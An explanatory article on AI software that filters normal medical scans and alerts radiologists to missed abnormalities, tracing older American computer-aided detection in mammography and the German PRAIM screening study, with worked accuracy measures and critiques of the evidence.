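# AI that filters normal scans and flags missed abnormalities in medical imaging

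## What a normal-findings filter does and how it differs from automated reading

A normal-findings filter is software that sorts medical scans by how likely they are to show disease and separates out those that look normal, so that people can spend less time on them. Some versions also warn a clinician who has just called a scan normal if the software rates it as highly suspicious. Developers have built such filters for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), chest X-rays and emergency CT scans. The filters are easiest to understand in breast screening, because a screening programme checks a very large number of healthy women for one disease, and the following years usually show whether each result was correct.

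### How radiologists read a scan today

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, looks at the scan and writes a report. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) describes that report as an opinion that depends on the patient's circumstances, history and earlier images. He says that reading a scan is not a simple choice between normal and abnormal.

Screening comes closer to such a choice. The women have no symptoms, and the programme only has to decide whether to call each of them back for further tests (recall). In Germany, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe the national programme, two radiologists independently read the four images of each woman. This is double reading. If either of them finds something suspicious, both discuss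 the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and if the suspicion survives, the woman comes back for ultrasound, further X-ray views or an MRI scan. American practice is leaner: one radiologist usually reads alone, as Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out. (Four of those five researchers work at the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices.)

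Second readers find cancers that first readers miss. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, the first readers' recalls uncovered 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised the cancer detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women screened and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Those readers worked without seeing each other's decisions, which matters because second readers who can see the first reader's decision seem to copy some of the recalls and so bypass arbitration, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. A software label on the screen might well influence a reader in a similar way, an effect called automation bias.

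Nearly all of this work confirms that nothing is wrong. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. Even most women referred for further checks don't have cancer. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that the programme referred 68,664 women the year before and found cancer in 16,677 of them, about one in four. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1% to 20% for the share of films with an abnormality.

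### How readers miss disease that is visible

Radiologists also miss visible abnormalities. Brady divides their errors into cognitive errors, where the radiologist notices an abnormality but misjudges it, and perceptual errors, where the radiologist does not notice an abnormality that is plain in retrospect. Perceptual errors make up 60–80% of the total. He also reproduces a classification of 1,269 errors from an American army hospital, in which 42% were abnormalities that nobody reported and another 22% were due to "satisfaction of search", where a radiologist finds one abnormality and stops looking for others. The errors came from case conferences, so the sample includes only mistakes that colleagues noticed and thought worth discussing.

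*Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* (Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues, 2020) provides a more direct measurement for breast screening. Panels of five radiologists reviewed mammograms taken two years before screening found cancer in 1,225 Norwegian women. They judged that 22% of the cancers had been obvious on the earlier images and should have led to recall, 32% had left faint or non-specific signs, and 46% had left none. The panels knew where each tumour later appeared, which makes a shadow much easier to call obvious. The 22% figure is therefore probably on the high side as a measure of fault, but it is more useful as a measure of what was visible.

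Some missed cancers are later found as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* reports 8.4 to 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screenings in programmes that screen every two years. Better reading could not have caught all of them. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* includes a review of 208 interval cancers from one trial, in which 26% had been missed on the earlier mammogram. In 42%, the reviewers found nothing on the earlier images, and the remaining 32% did not show on a mammogram even at diagnosis.

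Trained people seem to overlook visible tumours partly because tumours are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the daily work of 14 American radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence (the share of scans that show the disease). A clean version of the experiment is impossible because staff in a real clinic would notice if the cancer rate rose to 50%. But laboratory work with ordinary volunteers also suggests that rarity matters. In an experiment that *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes, people missed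 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Readers can also miss abnormalities they have looked at. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports a radiology experiment in which observers had looked directly at about 90% of the targets they missed. This weakens the case for software that tries to prevent misses by pointing to the suspicious spot.

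### One score and two thresholds

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a way of filtering scans called decision referral. Vara, a German company that sells screening software, funded the study. The algorithm scores each mammogram from 0 (no suspicion) to 1 (maximal suspicion). It classifies scans below a lower threshold as confidently normal and scans above an upper threshold as highly suspicious. Scans between the two thresholds go to the radiologist with no hint from the software.

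In the proposed product, a scan that the AI confidently classified as normal would arrive with a prefilled normal report. If the AI rated a scan highly suspicious, it would warn the radiologist only if they had already judged the scan unsuspicious. This safety-net alert comes after the radiologist's judgment because a radiologist who saw the AI's rating first might simply follow it.

Leibig and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of German screening mammograms. They set the lower one so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of cancer-free examinations scored below it. They then tested this arrangement on 82,851 examinations from two screening sites that had played no part in building the algorithm. Single radiologists at those sites had found 87.2% of the cancers (sensitivity) and correctly passed 93.4% of the women without cancer (specificity). The software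 did worse when it decided every scan using a single threshold, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%. When the same algorithm decided only the scans at the two ends of its scale and radiologists decided the rest, sensitivity was 89.8% and specificity was 94.3%, and the software alone correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations. The algorithm's mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the scale, where its score is least informative, and decision referral leaves those scans to radiologists.

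Choosing the lower threshold means trading the number of examinations cleared against the number of cancers missed. With the upper threshold fixed, setting the lower threshold so that 5% of cancers scored below it cleared 73.8% of examinations and gave a combined sensitivity of 88.3%. A more cautious setting, with only 1% of cancers below the threshold, cleared 44.5% of examinations and gave a combined sensitivity of 91.0%, with slightly more false alarms.

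These results come from a simulation on old records that treats every confident output as final. It assumes that radiologists accept every correct warning, which overstates performance because real radiologists sometimes dismiss one. It also assumes that they never catch a cancer the software has cleared, which understates performance because real radiologists sometimes do. The records contain no interval cancers. Every cancer in them was found by at least one of two human readers, so "sensitivity" here means the share of those cancers detected, and tumours that both readers missed are not counted. Vara's later commercial product uses two models instead of a single score, according to Eisemann and colleagues. One is tuned to miss few cancers when labelling scans normal, and the other to raise few false alarms when flagging scans as suspicious.

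### The measures, worked through on 10,000 screens

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. A filter tags 6,000 scans as normal, including those of 3 women with cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 3 | 5,997 | 6,000 |
| Not tagged | 57 | 3,943 | 4,000 |
| All | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Counting "not tagged" as the filter's positive result, the usual measures follow from the table:

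- Prevalence = all cancers / all scans = 60 / 10,000 = 0.6%
- Sensitivity = cancers not tagged / all cancers = 57 / 60 = 95%
- Specificity = healthy scans tagged / all healthy scans = 5,997 / 9,940 = 60.3%
- Negative predictive value = healthy scans tagged / all tagged scans = 5,997 / 6,000 = 99.95%
- Positive predictive value = cancers not tagged / all untagged scans = 57 / 4,000 = 1.4%

Almost any procedure for clearing scans has a high negative predictive value, because almost every scan is normal to begin with. The filter in the table reaches 99.95%. A bad filter that cleared 6,000 scans, including 12 of the 60 cancers, would reach 99.8%, and clearing 6,000 scans at random would miss about 36 cancers and still reach 99.4%. The three differ much more in sensitivity, which is 95% for the filter in the table, 80% for the bad filter and 40% for random clearing.

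Fan and colleagues give the general relation. Write π for the prevalence, Q for (1 − π)/π, and ρ for (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. Then:

Negative predictive value = Q / (ρ + Q)

At a prevalence of 0.6%, Q is about 166. A useless filter has ρ = 1 and a perfect one has ρ = 0, but with Q this large, the difference barely affects the negative predictive value. The effect is larger where disease is more common. If the same filter, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used on 10,000 chest X-rays of which 10% were abnormal, it would clear 50 diseased films instead of 3, and its negative predictive value would fall to 99.1%. A negative predictive value therefore means little without the prevalence.

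The filter also raises the share of cancers among the scans that remain. Of the 4,000 untagged scans, 1.4% have cancer, more than double the original 0.6%, but almost all are still cancer-free. This increase will probably reduce missed tumours only slightly, even though readers seem to miss many more when cancer is rare. The test cases in the Evans experiment raised the clinic's cancer rate from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the three researchers thought that change too slight to alter how their radiologists searched.

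Sensitivity is hard to measure in practice because someone has to find the 3 cleared cancers, and women who are not recalled usually get no further tests. A study that doesn't wait for interval cancers and the next screening round will count only the cancers noticed at the time and overestimate sensitivity.

### Who still looks at the scan

The same score can be used in very different ways. The table groups these by what happens to a scan the software rates as low risk, which affects whether those 3 cancers could still be found.

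| Arrangement | Who reads a low-risk scan | What a wrongly low score can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered queue | The same people as before, later in the day | Delay the diagnosis |
| Visible normal tag | The same people, who can see the tag | Make a reader look less carefully |
| Single reading | One reader instead of two | Remove the second chance to spot the cancer |
| No reading | Nobody | Leave the cancer until symptoms or the next screen |
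| Check after reading | The same people, before the software's result appears | Leave a human miss uncorrected |

Reordering the reading queue is the mildest use of a filter. Of the eleven chest X-ray studies that Vasilev and colleagues collected, two sorted films by urgency (one into normal, non-urgent and urgent, the other with a further "critical" class), while the remaining nine only separated normal from abnormal. Queue order can matter a good deal in an emergency department but much less in screening, where readers often work through a batch days after the images were taken.

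Vara's software, as used at German screening sites, combines a visible normal tag with a safety-net alert. Eisemann and colleagues found a higher cancer detection rate with it and no rise in recalls. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Ng and colleagues used AI software as a third reader after the human readers, and it could send a case to arbitration.

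If radiologists read scans just as they did before, an AI check afterward can only add recalls, which may find more cancers but may also call back more healthy women. Taking scans away from radiologists, by contrast, can only reduce recalls. Fan and colleagues explain that in studies that replay old records, the sensitivity of the whole workflow must therefore stay the same or fall, and its specificity must stay the same or rise, however good the filter is. These two figures alone can never show that removing the readers was a good idea.

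Simulations can estimate how many false recalls a filter avoids for each extra cancer it misses. Fan and colleagues reanalysed an American simulation by Yala and colleagues, in which the software removed 19.3% of mammograms from the queue. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. At that hospital's prevalence of 0.7%, this means roughly 70 fewer false recalls and a third of an extra missed cancer per 10,000 women, or about 200 false recalls avoided for each extra cancer missed. In an earlier estimate based on the behaviour of American radiologists, detecting one cancer was worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing one healthy woman. By that measure, the trade-off is slightly favourable. But the test set held fewer than 200 cancers, so the half-point loss of sensitivity amounts to about one woman, and Fan and colleagues could not establish any significant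 improvement.

Screening misses more cancers as the filter removes more examinations, but it also recalls fewer people. In Norwegian records that Larsen and colleagues analysed, ordinary double reading found 61 cancers per 10,000 examinations. Leaving the lowest-scoring 30% of examinations unread would have reduced that to 60, leaving 50% unread to 58, and leaving 70% unread to 53. Recalls would have fallen faster, from 320 per 10,000 to 260, 210 and 120. Whether 200 fewer recalls and 70% less reading justify missing 8 more cancers is a judgement for the screening programme, and it can't be made from the software's accuracy figures.

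### Where automated reading begins

Full automated reading is a much larger job than filtering. A system that replaced the radiologist's report would have to name and locate every finding, keep looking after the first abnormality, and weigh each finding against the patient's history and earlier images. It would also have to judge which findings matter, and Brady's remark that scans carry no labels marking the important abnormality applies to software as much as to people. All five filtering arrangements need only one number per scan, or at most a number and a marked region, and when the number is high a person works out what the finding is. Even the standalone mode that Leibig and colleagues tested, which decided every case, only sorted mammograms into suspicious and unsuspicious.

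This distinction does not hold for normal scans. A "normal" report has no findings to name or locate, so if the software clears a scan and nobody opens it, the software has done the entire reading. An arrangement in which radiologists don't read cleared scans is therefore already autonomous for those scans, however many radiologists read the others. In the worked example, a programme could truthfully say that radiologists decide every recall, even though no radiologist would have read the scans of 6,000 of its 10,000 women.

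How much an autonomous "normal" result rules out depends on the type of scan. On a screening mammogram, it means there is no sign of breast cancer. On a chest X-ray, it rules out many conditions at once. In most of the studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, "abnormal" covered between 9 and 75 kinds of pathology. The software does not need to tell them apart, but a "normal" result is correct only if none of them is present.

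### Two ways to miss a cancer

Even with a person involved, a filter can fail in two ways. The software can give a diseased scan a low score, and any reader who checks the scan may accept that score. Or the software can correctly flag an abnormality and the clinician can dismiss the alert.

The software's own sensitivity falls only when it labels a scan with cancer as normal. If it flags a cancer and the radiologist dismisses the alert, the cancer still counts as detected by the software, although the woman goes home undiagnosed, so a trial has to measure the radiologists and the software together. Lowering the threshold for "normal" lets fewer cancers through but gives radiologists more scans to read. Dismissed alerts are harder to prevent, because radiologists who have seen many false alerts have some reason to distrust the next one, and raising the alert threshold to reduce false alerts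 also removes some true ones.

The software can wrongly tag an examination as normal, and a radiologist can wrongly reject one of its safety-net alerts. In the German programme, radiologists using the software overruled the normal tag and found 20 cancers in examinations that carried it. They accepted fewer than half of the safety-net alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet say how many of the rejected alerts were correct, because that takes two to three years of follow-up.

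## Early computer-aided detection in American mammography

Radiologists were dismissing software alerts long before the German programme adopted them. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software began marking American mammograms in 1998. In 2008, radiologists used it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans. Large evaluations in 2007 and 2015 found no clear increase in cancers detected.

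### How the marks worked

The first approved system was ImageChecker, from the Californian company R2 Technology. CancerNetwork's *FDA approves ImageChecker computer system* says that the radiologist first read the film in the usual way. A laser scanner had digitized the same film, and a computer searched it for suspicious areas, which a video display marked on the mammogram. The radiologist looked at those areas again and decided whether to recall the woman. The software predated deep learning, in which a program learns what to look for from many labelled scans. Its programmers had largely chosen the patterns themselves, such as clusters of calcium specks and dense masses.

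The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker in June 1998 only to point out areas that might deserve a second look after the initial reading, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The software cleared no scans, so it did not reduce the amount of reading. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, radiologists also could not dismiss a finding they considered suspicious just because the software had not marked it.

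### Approval and payment

The early results looked good. In a study of 12,860 women that the same review describes, Freer and Ulissey had radiologists record a decision before and after seeing the software's marks. The radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers unaided and the other eight with the help of the marks, a gain of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

The manufacturer was once allowed to claim that, for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, ImageChecker could lead to early detection of another 30,500. In February 2002 the FDA approved a more modest claim, according to *P970058 S012*, beudamed's copy of the agency's record. It said the software could lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers, and only in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

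A law passed in late 2000 added $15 to Medicare's payment for mammograms that a clinic converted from film to digital form and analysed "with software to identify possible problem areas" (statute quoted in AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*). The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) put this into effect from April 2001. The payment limit for an ordinary screening mammogram was then $69.23, so the extra $15 raised it by about a fifth.

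*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used computer-aided detection on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and on 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. Insurers' payments were probably a large part of the reason, but clinics were also replacing film with digital machines, which made the software easier to run. By 2015 Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers paid over $20, and the national cost was more than $400 million a year.

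### The 2007 evaluation

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published their evaluation in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. They linked 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women to cancer registries and found that 2,351 of the women had been diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. The mammograms came from 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced ImageChecker during that time, so Fenton's team could compare their results before and after its introduction, and with those of the 36 facilities that never used it.

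After radiologists began using the software, they recalled nearly a third more women and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth, but the cancer detection rate barely changed. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance, because only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with the software. The team calculated that a reliable test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms.

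Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, also rose from 28% of detected cancers before the software to 37% after. DCIS often shows up as calcium specks, which the software was good at marking. It tends to be much less dangerous than invasive cancer, so finding more of it may save few lives.

Fenton's team estimated that the software led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer. The recall figure is close to the 162 that Fan and colleagues used as the worth of one detected cancer, which makes the trade roughly even. But this comparison assumes that the software really found additional cancers, and the detection rates showed little evidence that it did. An editorial by Ferris Hall, reported in MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, called the results surprising and disappointing.

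### The 2015 evaluation

Lehman and colleagues tested whether the 2007 results were due to old film or to radiologists still learning to use the software. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists had used the software for 495,818 of these examinations and worked without it for 129,807. Registries identified 3,159 cancers.

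| Measure | Film, before software | Film, after software | Digital, without software | Digital, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 | not measured | not measured |

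The film columns cover the seven facilities in the 2007 study that adopted the software, and the digital columns come from Lehman and colleagues. In the digital comparison, the only statistically significant difference in the table was the higher rate of DCIS. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience with it doesn't explain them.

Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, suggesting that the software did harm. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill but not differences between the women, and the software may have been used where the mammograms were harder to read. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this subgroup result, but they concluded more firmly that there was no case for continuing to pay extra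 for the software. Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering it in an accompanying commentary, adapted in The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015).

### How rarely a mark was right

Lehman and colleagues put the number of false marks at 2,000 to 4,000 per 1,000 women, or two to four on each examination. Suppose that 5 of those women have cancer and the software marks 4 of the 5 tumours, which is close to the 40 out of 49 it marked in Freer and Ulissey's study. Then:

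- Marks on a cancer = 4
- False marks = 2,000 to 4,000
- Share of marks that are right = 4 / 2,004 to 4 / 4,004, or about 0.2% to 0.1%

Even this overstates the software's value, because the radiologist would have found most of those four cancers anyway. A mark only helps if it falls on a cancer the radiologist has missed. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, this happens once per 1,000 women, so one mark in 2,000 to 4,000 is useful. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would see about two useful marks and 4,000 to 8,000 false ones in that time.

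In an Italian reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 82% of the cases without cancer, so a mark on a scan gave the radiologist very little information.

Radiologists had to reject nearly every mark, and those in Freer and Ulissey's study rejected 97.4%. But a correct mark looked just like a false one, and the cancers that needed a mark were those that had not looked like cancer on the first reading. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, gave eight radiologists 300 old examinations, including 66 in which the original reader had missed a cancer. When the software correctly marked one of these cancers, the radiologists ignored the mark 71% of the time.

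It seems likely that radiologists learned to ignore the software after years of false marks, but none of these studies followed individual readers' habits closely enough to prove it. Recall rates fit this explanation, since they jumped at facilities that had just adopted the software but were no higher with it than without it in the later digital data. However, later versions may also have made fewer false marks, and Fenton's team saw no sign of the effect fading over the months they studied.

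Missing marks could also mislead radiologists. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. The effect appeared in lesions without calcium specks. The software often missed cancers in difficult cases. In the Italian study, it failed to mark the site of the cancer in 15 of 31 women whose tumours later surfaced between screens. A radiologist who relied on the marks could therefore do worse than one working without them, which is one possible explanation for the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists.

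### Whether the comparisons hid a benefit

Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist then at the University of Chicago, argued that most of the discouraging studies used the wrong measure. AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports his example, in which 100 new cancers become detectable each year. Radiologists miss 20% of them without the software and 10% with it, and they find every missed cancer at the next annual screen.

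| Year | New cancers | Left from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with it | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Every later year | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The detection rate rises for one year and then returns to its original level, because fewer cancers from earlier years are left to find. But ten women a year are now diagnosed a year sooner. Comparing detection rates over several years would show almost none of this benefit.

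The argument is sound, and it applies to sensitivity as well as detection rates. Lehman and colleagues counted missed cancers only until a woman's next screen or for 12 months, whichever came first. A tumour that a radiologist overlooked one year and found at the next screen would usually not have counted as a miss, so earlier detection might not show up in their sensitivity figures either.

Nishikawa preferred studies in which the same radiologist reads each mammogram without the software and then with it. Across seven such studies, the software produced relative increases of 9.3% in sensitivity and 12.4% in recalls. These studies have biases too. Nishikawa pointed out that radiologists who know they will see the software's marks may look only briefly at the film first, which makes the software appear more helpful than it is. They may also read with extra care because colleagues will see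 the results, which makes the software appear less helpful.

The estimated number of false alarms for each extra cancer detected depends heavily on which studies are used. Health Imaging's *Medicare coverage fuels mammo CAD usage* reports an estimate by Karla Kerlikowske, based on pooled studies, of 50 extra cancers detected and 1,190 extra false alarms per 100,000 women. That is about 24 false alarms per cancer, compared with the 157 recalls that Fenton's team calculated. Nishikawa also objected to the pooled studies, because they mixed the two designs.

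If the software's real benefit was earlier diagnosis, the tumours should have been smaller and less advanced, and Nishikawa recommended checking for this. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up study published a month after AuntMinnie reported his talk, did so using 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. According to Radiology Today, specificity was lower with the software, and invasive cancers showed no improvement in size, stage or spread to the lymph nodes. This is the best available answer to Nishikawa's argument. There could still be a small benefit, since few cancers are missed and any change in those is hard to see among all the others, but a benefit on the scale of the early claims should have been visible.

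A randomised trial could have prevented much of this dispute. The one large trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), involved 31,057 women and compared one reader using the software with two readers. That comparison made sense for European programmes with double reading, but it could not show whether the software helped an American radiologist reading alone.

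### What newer software changes

The biggest change is the drop in false alerts. At the upper threshold that Leibig and colleagues chose, the AI would flag only about 20 of every 1,000 women without cancer. If those alerts also caught one missed cancer per 1,000 women, about one alert in 20 would be useful, instead of one in several thousand, and radiologists would have much better reason to take each one seriously.

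The FDA's 1998 approval already called for radiologists to read the film before seeing the software's marks, so the timing of safety-net alerts is not entirely new. In a busy clinic, however, nothing stopped a radiologist from glancing at the film and waiting for the marks. Safety-net alerts appear only after the radiologist has called a scan normal, and they are rare enough that the radiologist no longer has to dismiss marks on every scan.

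Cancer is rare, so most alerts will be false even at the stricter threshold, and radiologists can still reject the correct ones. A visible "normal" tag may strengthen the false reassurance that an unmarked film used to give. Later experiments have measured how far readers follow deliberately wrong AI advice.

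## PRAIM in Germany: normal tags and alerts after a reader says normal

PRAIM is a study of 461,818 women in the German breast screening programme. Radiologists at 12 sites could use Vara's software, which can tag examinations as normal and issue safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women with the software, without recalling more women. The estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction, because the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software.

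### Three paths through the software

Vara's software uses one deep-learning model for normal tags and another for alerts. Each scores the woman's images, taking account of any earlier mammograms. Vara set the thresholds so that the first model tags about 60% of examinations as normal and the second rates about 1.5% highly suspicious. The software gives no output for the rest, which radiologists read as they would without it.

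If the software tags an examination as normal, the tag appears in the radiologist's worklist before they open the images. The radiologist can also list only the tagged examinations and read them one after another. They still look at every scan and can overrule the tag. In one example from Eisemann and colleagues, both radiologists overruled the tag after seeing a mass in the right breast that turned out to be a 9 mm invasive cancer.

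A highly suspicious examination carries no tag. If the radiologist calls it normal, the safety-net alert appears and highlights the suspicious region. A radiologist who accepts the alert changes their assessment to suspicious, which sends the case to the consensus conference. If they reject it, the case goes to the conference only if the other radiologist has called the scan suspicious. In another of the published examples, both radiologists at first missed a distortion in the breast tissue, then changed their assessments after the alert. The distortion was a 9 mm invasive cancer.

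### Detection and recall

The study ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and involved 119 radiologists. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers filed their report in Vara's viewer, the program that displays the images. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other could not see its results. PRAIM therefore mostly compares two unaided readers with a pair in which only one reader was aided.

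| Measure | Raw, with software | Raw, without | Adjusted, with software | Adjusted, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the result met the study's test for noninferiority, which was to rule out a rise of more than 10%. In the raw figures, however, radiologists recalled 16% more women in the AI group, so the finding that the software did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment.

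### Correcting for the radiologists' choices

Feedback sessions during the study showed that some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program, and because for part of the study Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once. Switching moved cancers into the control group, since nearly all cancers are in untagged examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that a difference in use as small as 61.7% versus 66.8% would make the raw detection rates differ by 13.6% even if the software had no effect.

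The researchers therefore dropped their original analysis, ran simulations to find a method that could correct the bias, and chose overlap weighting. For each team of radiologists, and separately for tagged and untagged examinations, they estimated the probability that the team would use the software. They then weighted each examination read with the software by the probability of not using it, and each examination read without it by the probability of using it.

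If a team used the software for 900 of its 1,000 tagged examinations, each of those 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 gets 0.9, so each group counts as 90 examinations. A team that used the software for half of its 1,000 examinations counts as 250 in each group, and a team that always used it contributes nothing. The result therefore mainly describes teams that switched between the two programs.

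Adjusting the published counts only to give both groups the same share of tagged examinations widens the gap in detection to 6.9 against 5.6 cancers per 1,000, and the gap in recalls to 46.6 against 36.4 per 1,000. The recall rates must therefore have come out level because the weighting also compares each team with itself. Presumably the teams that used the software most were already recalling more women. Correcting for that is reasonable, but the finding of similar recall rates depends entirely on it.

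Eisemann and colleagues checked the method with a placebo analysis, replacing the software with a sham intervention that could have no effect. A sound method should find no difference, and theirs found a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They take this to mean that no bias from the radiologists' choices remained, but the analysis tests only whether the method removes the kind of selection they had built into their model. Radiologists may also have chosen for other reasons, which the analysis does not test.

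Such selection could push the result either way. A radiologist might open an untagged scan, see a mass and switch programs for the better zoom, which would make the software look less useful than it is. But the software rated 3.7% of untagged examinations in the AI group highly suspicious, against 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have contained slightly more cancer to begin with. Comparing each team with itself would remove this difference if it came from the sites, but not if radiologists were picking individual cases. Further adjustment for age, breast density and screening round left the 17.6% unchanged, which suggests those factors don't explain the result, but only random assignment could have dealt with the other differences between the groups.

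According to the paper's declaration of interests, Vara funded PRAIM and helped design it, interpret the data and write the report. Three of the 14 authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five more were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers. Researchers at the University of Lübeck ran the statistical analysis, and the team released an anonymised dataset and its code so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

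### From alert to diagnosis

The alerts provide evidence that does not depend on the weighting.

| Step, in the AI group | Examinations | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Software rates the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist calls it normal and sees an alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepts the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalls the woman | 541 | 50% |
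| Tests confirm cancer | 204 | 38% |

The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. This agreement is probably the best reason to believe that the software helped radiologists find more cancer. About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, whereas at most one mark in 2,000 from the older American software was useful. Alerts were also rare, about one for every 117 examinations.

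Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be too strong. In their dataset, an alert counts as accepted if any reader accepted it. Another reader may already have called the same scan suspicious, which alone would have sent it to the consensus conference. So the alerts alone may have uncovered fewer than 204 cancers.

The consensus conference dismissed half of the cases in which a radiologist had accepted an alert. This is largely why recalls did not rise sharply, as they had when American clinics first adopted computer-aided detection. Among the women the conference recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

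### Whether the tags make radiologists less careful

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those the software rated highly suspicious. Reading times were available only for examinations read in Vara's viewer. These times don't show how long the same scans would have taken without a tag, and a scan that looks clearly normal to software is probably quick for a radiologist to read anyway.

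Eisemann and colleagues argue that late alerts limit automation bias, but they also suggest that normal tags "may exploit automation bias" by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. A radiologist who defers to a tag, however, will do so whether or not the woman has cancer. Reading tagged scans one after another could add to the risk of missed cancers, because readers seem to miss more when disease is rare. In the AI group, radiologists found only one cancer for about every 7,700 tagged examinations.

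The software can also influence the first reading, even though the alert comes afterward. Vara's worklist can show the untagged examinations separately under the label "potentially suspicious", so radiologists may know before they open a scan that the software has not tagged it as normal. They also know that an alert may follow if they miss something, so they may look less carefully the first time. Nishikawa raised the same worry about studies of the older software.

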